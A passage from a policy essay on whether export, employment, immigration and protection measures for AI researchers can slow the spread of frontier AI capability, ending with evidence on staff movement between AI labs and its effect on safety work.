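Taiwan has since become much stricter. Besides the travel rule, a 2022 amendment to its National Security Act punishes the theft of key technologies for a foreign power with up to 12 years in prison. By April 2022, investigators were looking into about 100 Chinese companies suspected of recruiting engineers illegally, Reuters reported. Some of these companies pose as Taiwanese or foreign businesses. In 2025 Taiwan's investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to open an office and hire staff in Taiwan. Engineers at such an office work without leaving Taiwan and may not know who their employer is.

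South Korea combines contracts with heavy penalties. Its strategic-industries law lets a company agree with designated specialists that they will not join a foreign competitor. Since July 2025, anyone who leaks a "national core technology" for use abroad faces at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (about $4.7 million at the time). Prosecutors still find new cases, and in December 2025 they charged ten people over the alleged transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. They said one engineer had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand, leaving no download for Samsung's security staff to detect.

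The number of prosecutions can't show whether these laws work, because more cases could mean more theft or better policing. The laws have not ended the recruiting, but they have probably made it slower and more expensive, since Chinese companies would have little reason to use front companies if they could advertise openly.

### Non-competes and paid notice periods

In a non-compete clause, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Companies can use these clauses without any new law where courts enforce them. The best evidence on the effects of enforcement comes from an accident in Michigan.

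Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 the legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently without noticing. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, 2009) uses patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers before and after the repeal, in Michigan and in other states that continued to refuse enforcement. Because nobody had lobbied for the repeal or seen it coming, a change in mobility that appeared only in Michigan was probably due to the new law. The study also accounts for the troubles of the car industry, which dominates the state's economy.

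Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to the other states. It fell considerably more among inventors in narrow technical fields, who have few potential employers other than competitors. Most frontier AI researchers are specialists of this kind, so the average probably understates how much enforcement would reduce their mobility. But even in narrow fields, enforcement fell far short of stopping all moves.

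Non-competes are meant to keep knowledge inside companies, but a later study by Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming, *Regional disadvantage?* (2015), found that enforcing them in Michigan pushed inventors to move to states where courts would not. The effect was stronger for inventors with more collaborators and more influential patents.

The research design is strong, but applying its lesson to countries takes some caution, because moving to California from London or Seoul is much harder than moving from Detroit, which requires no visa. Top AI researchers can usually find a sponsor, though, and the place they would most want to go is California, which has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their competitors have their headquarters there. A federal rule banning most non-competes nationwide never took effect, because a Texas judge struck it down in 2024 and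 the Federal Trade Commission dropped its appeal a year later.

Non-competes can also waste skill. In separate research, Marx found that engineers bound by them were more likely to take a job outside their field after leaving, often at lower pay. This damages the engineers' careers, but a government that wants fewer people practicing a dangerous skill may see it as a benefit, since tacit knowledge fades without use.

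Paid notice periods, often called garden leave, are less harsh because the employee is still paid. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to paid non-competes of up to a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had joined Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair about how to escape these terms.

AI changes a lot in a year. If half of the unpublished results a researcher remembers went out of date every six months, only a quarter would still be useful to the next employer after a year's paid leave. General skill and judgment would fade more slowly. The leave would be expensive, but the richest labs could afford it. At Anthropic's average compensation of about $107,000 a month, a year's leave for 100 people would cost $128 million, compared with total employee costs of $1.7 billion in a single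 quarter.

Labs can't simply agree to stop hiring one another's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had such agreements in the 2000s. The Justice Department sued them in 2010 for breaking antitrust law, and they later paid their employees $415 million. Even an agreement made for safety reasons would face the same legal problem unless a government authorized it.

### Suing over secrets

Trade-secret law doesn't forbid anyone to change jobs. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over the misuse of specific information, but a court may not block someone from taking a new job merely because of what that person knows. The court needs evidence of a real threat to misuse the secrets.

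Trade secret cases are easiest to win when someone has copied files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model after selling about $7 million of xAI stock. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI over a wider hiring campaign, but in February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of the complaint because hiring people who had taken secrets did not by itself show that OpenAI had asked for or used those secrets. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

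Criminal cases follow the same pattern. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer charged in 2024, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had uploaded more than a thousand files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. If he had taken only what he could remember from the files, the government would have struggled to prove its case.

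The threat of a lawsuit may still do some good by giving the new employer a reason to warn recruits against bringing documents from their old employer and to put them on projects different from their old work for the first few months. But suing costs companies little, and an engineer may have to pay lawyers for years even if the case against her is weak. American civil courts also have little power over foreign governments.

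### Attacks on scientists

Some governments have tried to stop experts by killing them. Frazier cites research by Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, who count more than 100 nuclear scientists captured, threatened, injured or killed since 1944. In 1980 Yahia El-Meshad, who led Iraq's nuclear program, was found beaten to death in a Paris hotel. Attackers killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the longtime head of Iran's weapons work, died in an ambush in November 2020. In June 2025 Israel killed nine more, by Frazier's count, though Israel's ambassador to France put the number at at least 14.

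The Iranian program grew after the earlier killings. Iran had roughly doubled its installed centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent, and by the following spring Iran was enriching to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The program might have grown faster had the men lived, and enrichment is a different task from designing a bomb. The killings in 2025 coincided with the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, so nobody can tell how much they contributed to the delay. By then the program was decades old and had trained many replacements, and killing its leaders could not remove what the others knew.

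The case for killing AI researchers would be weaker still, even setting aside that it is abhorrent. Most are civilians who work on commercial products. Their field has thousands of skilled people, and much of what they know is already in papers and models. An attack could also start a war or provoke revenge against researchers elsewhere.

Frazier nevertheless thinks AI experts are "dangerously exposed" and asks the US government to consider protecting them. His most ambitious option is modeled on witness protection and would provide guards and perhaps an offer to move to a city with better policing. A lighter version would subsidize the security that labs already provide. The smallest step would be a channel for labs to tell the FBI and other agencies about planned trips abroad, worrying messages and suspicious activity. He writes that any program would have to be voluntary because the US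 Constitution protects freedom of movement.

Choosing who qualifies for protection is a harder problem than paying for it. Frazier puts the yearly cost of witness protection at a little over $80,000 per person. At that rate, protecting 300 people would cost about $24 million a year, less than some companies pay a single researcher. Guarding people who keep their own names and jobs would cost more. An official list of irreplaceable people would be extremely useful to an attacker, and gathering them in one city, which Frazier suggests would save money, would make them easier to find.

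Protection can also turn into control. Frazier cites Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet geneticist whose government began keeping a file on him in 1929, arrested him in 1940, and held him in prison, where he died. An agency that tracks every researcher's travel plans to keep them safe has most of what it needs to stop them from leaving. Frazier therefore wants outside oversight of any program. He also wants clearer international law. The rules of war protect civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about whether a scientist who works on a weapon does so. The question is harder still for an engineer whose company sells the same model to hospitals and to an army.

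### Borders, remote work and the right to leave

Most travel restrictions are based on the assumption that experts must leave to share their know-how. But a researcher in Hangzhou can advise a start-up in Dubai by video call, and one in California can work for ByteDance or Alibaba at their American offices. Former Soviet weapons experts could likewise help foreign programs by fax or by teaching foreign students at home. Exit controls don't prevent this kind of help. Rules that forbid the help itself, such as the US-persons rule and Article 13 of Order 837, can apply to experts who never travel. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* notes that the Chinese regulation also covers remote work. But officials can't realistically monitor every call, and the surveillance needed to enforce such a rule well would drive away many of the experts it was meant to keep.

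Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on remotely than by working side by side, so stopping experts from travelling may still slow a transfer. It may have less effect when the recipient is a strong lab that needs only a few unpublished results.

International law allows some limits. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone is free to leave any country, and a government may restrict this only by law and only where necessary for aims such as national security. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it, and US courts have accepted narrow restrictions. In 1981 the Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. Agee had signed a secrecy agreement and had announced his plans. An AI engineer who wants a better job is in a very different position,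 and a secret list of people barred from leaving, with no written reasons, would be hard to defend under either the covenant or US case law.

Gerber and Ball's survey of Russian scientists suggests that narrow limits can win support even from the people they affect. For AI, a paid notice period of six months to a year for the few people who know a lab's most dangerous unpublished methods would probably provide the most delay for the least harm. It would have to cover remote consulting as well as formal employment. California would also need to permit it, since its courts might treat even a paid ban on competing as void.

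## Can immigration policy slow the spread of AI capability?

Exit controls and employment contracts apply to researchers who already know a lab's methods. The receiving country sets immigration policy, which usually affects researchers earlier, when they are students or recent graduates. People who worry about losing an AI lead to China disagree about whether to admit Chinese researchers. Some would keep them out because they may take home what they learn in America. Others would bring in as many as possible because each one who settles in America is one fewer working for a rival program.

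In *Brain Scanning*, which covers science in general, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025) call the loss of American-trained scientists to China a "significant force multiplier" for its military technology, and warn that returnees can help China get around export controls. They recommend stricter vetting, but also better jobs to keep scientists in the United States. Anyone who wants both to retain scientists and to limit what China gains from them has to decide how to treat an applicant who might stay for life or leave after five years.

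### The 2020 ban on some Chinese graduate students

The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) bars certain Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. The ban has no end date and applies to people who receive money from, or have ever studied at or worked for, an organization that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. It exempts undergraduates, green-card holders, spouses of Americans, and people in fields that would not help the Chinese military.

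The proclamation names neither the organizations nor the fields. Law and Border, an immigration law firm, notes that a State Department fact sheet lists AI among the covered fields, but that the government has not said which fields are exempt. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) assumes that the ban mainly affects graduates of 11 universities, including seven with long-standing ties to the defense industry. The universities' employment reports suggest that about 2,850 of their 2019 graduates went straight to further study in the United States. Allowing for others who went later, the paper estimates, with low confidence, that the ban would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of new Chinese graduate students in science and engineering.

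The ban is poorly aimed at frontier AI. Tsinghua and Peking University, which train many of China's best AI researchers, are not among the 11. Under this reading, the ban would not have stopped Yang Zhilin, the Tsinghua graduate who founded Moonshot. Some people have proposed adding the elite universities. That would block more future founders, but also many more people who would have spent their careers in American labs.

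If the doctoral students whom the ban excludes were as likely to stay for five years as other recent Chinese graduates, then of every 100 turned away, 83 would have stayed and 17 would have left with an American education, not all of them for China. The real ratio is probably less lopsided, because students from defense universities may be more likely to go home, and master's students probably are too. Stopping a few people might justify the loss in a field such as missile guidance, but that is much harder to argue for machine learning, which students can learn very well in Beijing.

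In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, estimated that applying this policy to all 18 critical technologies on the government's list would probably affect more than 100,000 students from China and Hong Kong. But in August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026) cites figures showing that student visas issued to Chinese citizens fell 34 percent from 2024, to 40,034. These figures cover every subject and don't show how many students the government refused and how many never applied.

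A US rule issued in July 2026 would have limited student visas to four years, although American doctorates commonly take five or six (Chen, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, 2026). A federal judge blocked the rule in September (CGTN, *US judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists*, 2026), but a student choosing between Stanford and Tsinghua that month could not have known which rules would apply halfway through the degree.

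The Carnegie Endowment names tighter visa rules and more jobs in China's AI industry as the two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers now stay in China. It does not estimate how much each contributed.

### Controlling what foreigners may learn

A government can also admit researchers but limit what they see. Under American deemed-export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Describing the technology or showing it on a screen can be enough. If a company would need a license to send a chip-making process to Shanghai, it also needs one before teaching the process to a Chinese engineer in Arizona.

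The export rules exempt green-card holders and refugees, and otherwise go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. They don't cover published information or research that a university intends to publish. American Action Forum's *The Immigration Suspension Impacting Chinese International Students* (2020) suggested that the 2020 ban might be redundant because universities already had export controls and an extra visa check for sensitive subjects. This argument is less persuasive for AI, because so much university AI research is meant for publication and is therefore outside the export rules.

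Deemed-export rules protect only technology on the control list, which has covered chip production much better than the training of language models. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule adding the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list, but it dropped the rule in May before companies had to comply. An American lab could usually show a Chinese employee its data recipes and failed experiments without a license.

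The government could put such algorithmic secrets on the list. But because so many of the labs' researchers are Chinese, a lab would need many licenses or would have to divide its staff by nationality. Dividing the staff might protect some secrets, but it would also make the excluded researchers less useful to the lab and more likely to leave.

Britain vets people individually under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Citizens of most countries need a certificate before they start graduate study or research in certain sensitive subjects, including AI. Citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other friendly countries are exempt. The scheme began in 2007 with a focus on weapons of mass destruction. Britain added advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and began to vet researchers as well as students in 2021. Officials consider each applicant's project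 and background, which should lead to fewer mistakes than a blacklist of universities. The Guardian reported that they refused 1,104 people in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Applicants get little explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether the increase reflects better detection or a lower threshold for suspicion.

The most restrictive rules come from the UN Security Council. Resolution 2270, adopted in 2016, requires every country to prevent specialized teaching of North Koreans in subjects that could help their country's nuclear and missile programs. These subjects include aerospace engineering and "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences." A 2006 resolution made a weaker request about Iranians. It lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned with other UN sanctions in September 2025, though Russia and China dispute that it is back in force.

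Even these bans are hard to apply. The Netherlands, where A. Q. Khan had copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s, closed some nuclear sites and courses to Iranians in 2008 unless they obtained an exemption. In 2012 its Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, because the government had not justified singling out everyone of one nationality. In 2016 a UN panel reported that a UN-affiliated space-science center in India had trained North Koreans for years.

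A ban shared by nearly all countries leaves an excluded student few alternatives, but a Chinese student rejected by the United States alone can apply to universities in Toronto or Singapore, or stay at a Chinese university that is among the best in the world for AI. Exclusion by one country can therefore keep a student from gaining experience in that country's labs, but it does little to prevent them from getting a general education in AI.

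### How suspicion helped a rival

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became one of America's leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and in 1945 he went to Germany to question Wernher von Braun, who had led development of the V-2 missile. In 1950, not long after Qian applied for American citizenship, the FBI accused him of having been a Communist, and he lost his security clearance. He denied the accusation and made plans to leave for China. Officials detained him, then confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years, partly so that the secrets he knew would become outdated.

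Qian sailed home in September 1955, after the American and Chinese governments held talks and China released captured American airmen. Within about a year he was running China's new missile research institute. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary who had tried to keep him in the United States, called the affair the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

The delay probably made some of Qian's secrets obsolete. But China mainly needed someone who knew how to organize a missile program and train its engineers, and Qian still knew how after five years in Los Angeles. China would presumably have built missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied a missile to copy and sent engineers until 1960. A supporter of exclusion could conclude instead that Qian should never have been able to study rocketry in America. But the United States would then have lost 15 years of his work, and he joined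 China's missile program only after he was accused.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was meant to catch economic spies. Many of its academic cases accused scientists of hiding Chinese jobs or funding on grant applications. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in 2021 and found that only about a quarter included charges of economic espionage, while nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT. The official who ended the initiative said he had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception.

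Surveys suggest that the damage went far beyond the people charged. In 2021 the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, asked scientists who were not American citizens whether the initiative or FBI investigations had affected their plans to stay in the United States. Forty-two percent of the Chinese scientists said yes, compared with 7 percent of the others. In a survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. However, an Asian American scholars' group helped recruit the participants, which may have made frightened researchers more likely to respond, and many people who think about leaving never go.

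A 2024 working paper by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and two colleagues provides better evidence of what people did. They used career histories to compare ethnically Chinese graduate students with others, and found that between 2016 and 2019 the Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral program. Those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay in the United States after graduating. In both cases they were more likely to go to another English-speaking country instead. The comparison accounts for changes that affected all students, but it can't separate the effect of the China Initiative from the effects of visa delays or the general hostility between the two governments.

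These results fit the evidence on AI researchers. The great majority of researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who were already working in America stayed, but the later conference data suggest that fewer new people came. Leaving may be harder than deciding not to apply from Beijing, because a doctoral student already in America may have a family or a job offer there. KrASIA quotes a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance because "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too."

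### Recruiting experts so that a rival can't

Governments have sometimes recruited scientists partly to keep them from working for another country. After the Second World War, Project Paperclip brought more than 1,500 German specialists, including von Braun, to the United States, even though many had Nazi pasts. American officials wanted their skills and wanted to deny those skills to the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union recruited or seized many other German specialists and used them to help reproduce the V-2. It sent most of them home in the 1950s, once its own engineers had learned enough, and launched the first satellite in 1957.

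The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 was closer to a pure nonproliferation measure. It let up to 750 scientists with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced defense work immigrate to the United States without a job offer. The science centers addressed the same fear by paying experts to stay where they were.

Current proposals on AI immigration mainly aim to help the United States compete. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sent the White House a set of recommendations. They would add AI fields to the list of shortage occupations, for which employers don't have to show that no American is available, and let AI researchers renew their visas without leaving the country. They would also give leftover green cards to AI talent, allow the spouses of people with extraordinary-ability visas to work, and start a recruitment program modeled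 on Operation Paperclip. Another proposal would give visa holders clear guidance on following export-control rules when they found companies. IFP describes the people it wants as contributing to "AI dominance." *Superintelligence Strategy* also treats easier immigration as a way to compete.

Immigrants contribute a great deal to American AI. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) cites a study which found that two thirds of America's 50 "most promising" AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia, in the article KrASIA republished, that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that he finds it hard to imagine anything stolen could match that contribution. This is a good answer to the charge that admitting them weakens the United States. It is less useful for nonproliferation, because a country can gain more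 than it loses and still give a rival the one method that rival needed.

In the autumn of 2019, *Skilled and Mobile* asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences which countries they had more than a 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 responded. Fifty-eight percent of respondents outside the United States named it, compared with 35 percent for Britain and 28 percent for Canada. China appealed mainly to people who had studied there as undergraduates, 53 percent of whom were considering moving back.

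Ninety-one percent of respondents said professional opportunities were important in deciding where to move, and 66 percent said the same of the political climate. Only 47 percent mentioned the ease of immigration or incentives to immigrate. But 69 percent of those living in the United States considered visa problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there, compared with 44 percent in Britain and no more than 18 percent in China, Germany, France or Switzerland. Better visa rules would therefore probably help the United States more than most countries, because people already want to go there. They wouldn't draw people to a country that is otherwise unattractive, and they might do little for researchers who fear the American government.

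The survey predates the pandemic, the 2020 ban and the recent growth of China's AI companies. Only 21 respondents lived in China, too few to show how many researchers the United States could attract from there. A 25 percent chance of moving is also much weaker than a plan to move.

### Who can afford a $100,000 visa?

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreigners for a few years. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1Bs, which had previously cost employers about $2,000 to $5,000 each. A federal judge ruled the fee illegal in June 2026, and an appeals court declined in July to restore it while the government appealed, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reports that in September Trump nevertheless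 extended the order imposing the fee. The fee has never applied to renewals or to people already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs.

The $100,000 H-1B fee seems to have had little effect on frontier labs' hiring. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's H-1B applications more than tripled and Anthropic's rose from about 10 to nearly 60, while those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft fell steeply. Both AI companies were already growing fast, and application counts can include people who already work in America. But Fortune convincingly explains the difference by the number of workers each company sponsors. Amazon sponsors thousands, whereas a lab hiring a few hundred researchers can easily pay the fee, which at Anthropic is less than the average employee's compensation for one month.

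Large outsourcing firms, which hire much less specialized staff, reportedly filed 92 percent fewer H-1B registrations (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*, 2026). The fee is nearly the opposite of what one would design to restrict the spread of frontier know-how, since it deters ordinary programmers and lets the richest labs recruit whomever they like.

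The government's next proposal could matter more for AI because most foreign AI researchers enter the profession as students. On October 8, 2026, the government proposed fees of $70,000 and $30,000 for the two work permits that let foreign students take jobs after they graduate, according to the law firm Jackson Hertogs. A frontier lab could probably pay the fees, but a university or a new company might not be able to, so more of the foreign graduates who stay would end up at the labs that already have the most chips. This might reduce the number of new frontier developers, but it would strengthen the existing ones.

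Keeping people out can also move the work abroad. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which Glennon found that each rejected H-1B visa led multinational companies to hire an average of 0.4 people overseas, or 0.9 at the most international companies. The new jobs were mainly in China, India and Canada. The study was not specific to AI research, but American companies do AI research in China too. He Kaiming, for example, helped develop ResNet at Microsoft's Beijing lab. A researcher turned away by the United States may end up training colleagues in the country that worried American officials.

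### A two-country model

The same recruitment can serve different aims, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose a country's AI research output in each period is the square root of the product of its number of researchers and its computing power. Doubling only one of these raises output by about 41 percent, and doubling both doubles it.

The leader has 900 researchers and 100 units of computing power, so it produces 300 units of output per period (√900 × √100 = 30 × 10). The rival has 400 researchers and 25 units of computing power, so it produces 100 (√400 × √25 = 20 × 5). If a dangerous capability takes 1,000 units of accumulated output, the leader reaches it after 3.3 periods and the rival after 10. The table shows what happens when 100 researchers end up somewhere else.

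| Change | Leader's output | Leader's time | Rival's output | Rival's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3.3 | 100 | 10 |
| They leave the rival to build the leader's models | 316 | 3.2 | 87 | 11.5 |
| They leave the rival to do safety work for the leader | 300 | 3.3 | 87 | 11.5 |
| They join the leader from a country with no frontier program | 316 | 3.2 | 100 | 10 |
| The leader expels them and they join the rival | 283 | 3.5 | 112 | 8.9 |

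When researchers leave the rival to build the leader's models, the rival loses a quarter of its staff, while the leader's staff grows by only a ninth. Whether this counts as nonproliferation depends on the source of the danger. If the world is in danger as soon as anyone has the capability, the date the leader gets it matters most, and recruitment brings that date slightly closer. If each additional developer adds to the danger, delaying the rival by 1.5 periods may justify letting the leader get there slightly sooner.

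Recruiting the same 100 people for safety work delays the rival without speeding up the leader, as long as their work doesn't also help the leader build stronger models. This is the clearest case in which attracting researchers serves nonproliferation. A government could encourage it by offering visas and research grants together. An ordinary work visa lets the employer choose the projects, and the employer may have promised the recruit a job on the next large model.

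Recruiting from a country without a frontier program is pure racing, since the leader speeds up and the rival stays where it was.

The last row of the table shows Qian's case on a larger scale, and it is the worst result for a government worried about its rival. Real exclusion would usually do less damage, because many of the people turned away would go to a third country, as the study of Chinese graduate students found, and others would leave AI.

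### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that everyone who moves stays. Suppose 10 of the 100 go back. The rival then has 310 researchers, including 10 who know how the leader works. For the rival to produce 100 units per period again, each returnee would have to do the work of 10 people who never left. Most won't be that valuable, but the founder of a major lab might be. Recruiting large numbers can therefore slow the rival on average but occasionally give it the person who makes it competitive again.

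Knowledge can also flow back through emigrants' contacts at home. In the model, the rival makes up for the loss of 100 people if these contacts make its remaining staff about 15 percent more productive.

Recruiting a rival's researchers can speed the rival up if it copies the leader. Suppose the rival relies on distillation and published methods, and always reaches each capability one period after the leader, however many researchers it has. Recruiting 100 of its researchers would then let it reach the capability in 4.2 periods instead of 4.3, because the leader would get there sooner. China's developers do some research of their own and some copying, so the true effect of recruitment on them is somewhere between this result and the original calculation, and the argument that recruitment slows them down is weaker the more they copy.

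The model also assumes that researchers' contribution always grows with the square root of their number. If it grew with the fourth root instead, and the rival still started at 100, losing 100 people would delay the rival by about 0.7 periods rather than 1.5. AI systems might weaken the effect of researcher numbers in this way as they take over more of the research.

Finally, a rival can train replacements. If it adds 25 researchers at the end of each period until it has 400 again, it reaches the threshold after 10.3 periods, so most of the delay disappears. China's universities could replace 100 ordinary researchers quickly, though replacing experienced leaders would take longer. A Gulf state that depends on foreign staff might be unable to replace either group for many years, so recruiting its researchers away would delay its program far more than China's.

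## What does staff movement between AI companies do to safety?

The two-country calculation included the number of researchers but not how careful they were. Researchers who change companies bring their level of caution with them as well as their skills. Their moves can spread good safety habits, gather cautious people at one employer, or create a new competitor. When people leave a safety team, the team can also lose knowledge of which tests gave misleading results and which problems it never solved.

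### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit can push an employer to improve if the loss hurts and managers understand why people are leaving. But the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organization then loses its best critics. Exit and voice can also work together, since managers listen more carefully to someone who has another offer.

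Hirschman added that some exits are incomplete, because people can still be affected by an organization after they leave it. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people educated in public schools. A researcher who quits a lab is likewise still affected by its models, and so has a reason to keep criticizing it from outside.

Whether a safety researcher's move helps depends a good deal on whether the first lab was acting on its safety staff's findings. Suppose every ten safety researchers catch half of the dangerous flaws that would otherwise get through, and two labs have 20 researchers each. Each lab then misses a quarter of its flaws. If ten researchers move from one lab to the other, the first lab misses half and the second an eighth, so the average share missed rises from 25 to 31 percent. If the first lab was ignoring its safety staff, it loses nothing when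 they leave, and the second lab still catches more flaws.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Anthropic's founders chose to leave OpenAI. One of them, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. He hoped for a "race to the top," in which a company that behaves well pushes its rivals to copy it.

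In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some of this was copying, but nobody had to change jobs for it to happen, because Anthropic's policy was public and governments were asking companies for such documents.

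The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's managers had rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022 partly because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude that summer and held it back. If The Atlantic's account is right, the departure of cautious people from OpenAI helped start the commercial race that worried them, though Google and Meta were working on chatbots too.

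OpenAI still had safety staff after 2020. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work on keeping superintelligent systems under human control, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune later reported that the team never got that much. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

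By his own account, Leike first raised his concerns inside OpenAI and left when that failed. He joined Anthropic within two weeks, and some of his team followed. Sutskever founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work (the effort to make models do what their developers intend), left for Anthropic in August and moved to Thinking Machines six months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also quit, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety at OpenAI had left.

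These departures are good evidence that cautious people moved from one company to another, but weaker evidence about the effect on OpenAI's models, because outsiders can't see which tests the company skipped or which warnings it missed. OpenAI did set up a board safety committee eleven days after Leike publicly criticized the company. That may have been the discipline Hirschman described or a response to bad publicity, and outsiders can't tell which.

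### The price of criticism

A company can make it expensive for employees to speak out even after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, at the risk of losing about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had Altman's signature on them.

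Within days OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements and said it would not take their equity. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to stop enforcing such terms against people who warn about risks. Anthropic had also used some non-disparagement agreements, and in July it said that people who had signed them could raise safety concerns.

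The dispute matters when judging a lab's safety from what former employees say. If the most critical ones have signed agreements limiting what they can say, public statements will make the lab look better than it is. Since January 2026, California law has barred frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for handling catastrophic risks if they report a danger to the authorities. The law does not give these employees a general right to tell the public.

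### Who keeps its staff?

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many recruits were still at each company after two years. The British data company Zeki used public information to compare arrivals with departures among 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's results. The table shows both measures alongside grades from the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts assess companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

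| Company | Still there after two years | Hires per departure, 2025 | Grade, December 2024 | Grade, July 2025 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | D+ | C− | C |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | D+ | C | C+ |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | F | D | D |

Anthropic leads in both retention and the ratio of hires to departures, but its retention margin over DeepMind means little because Anthropic was still small when the people in that comparison joined. Fast growth also inflates the ratio of hires to departures. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI. Combined with the ratios, these rates imply that about 4 percent of Anthropic's researchers and engineers and about 14 percent of OpenAI's leave each year. These estimates are rough because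 the growth rates are averages since 2022. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) found that about 9 percent of engineers leave large technology companies each year.

People also tend to move toward Anthropic. SignalFire found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). In Zeki's more recent data, a quarter of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

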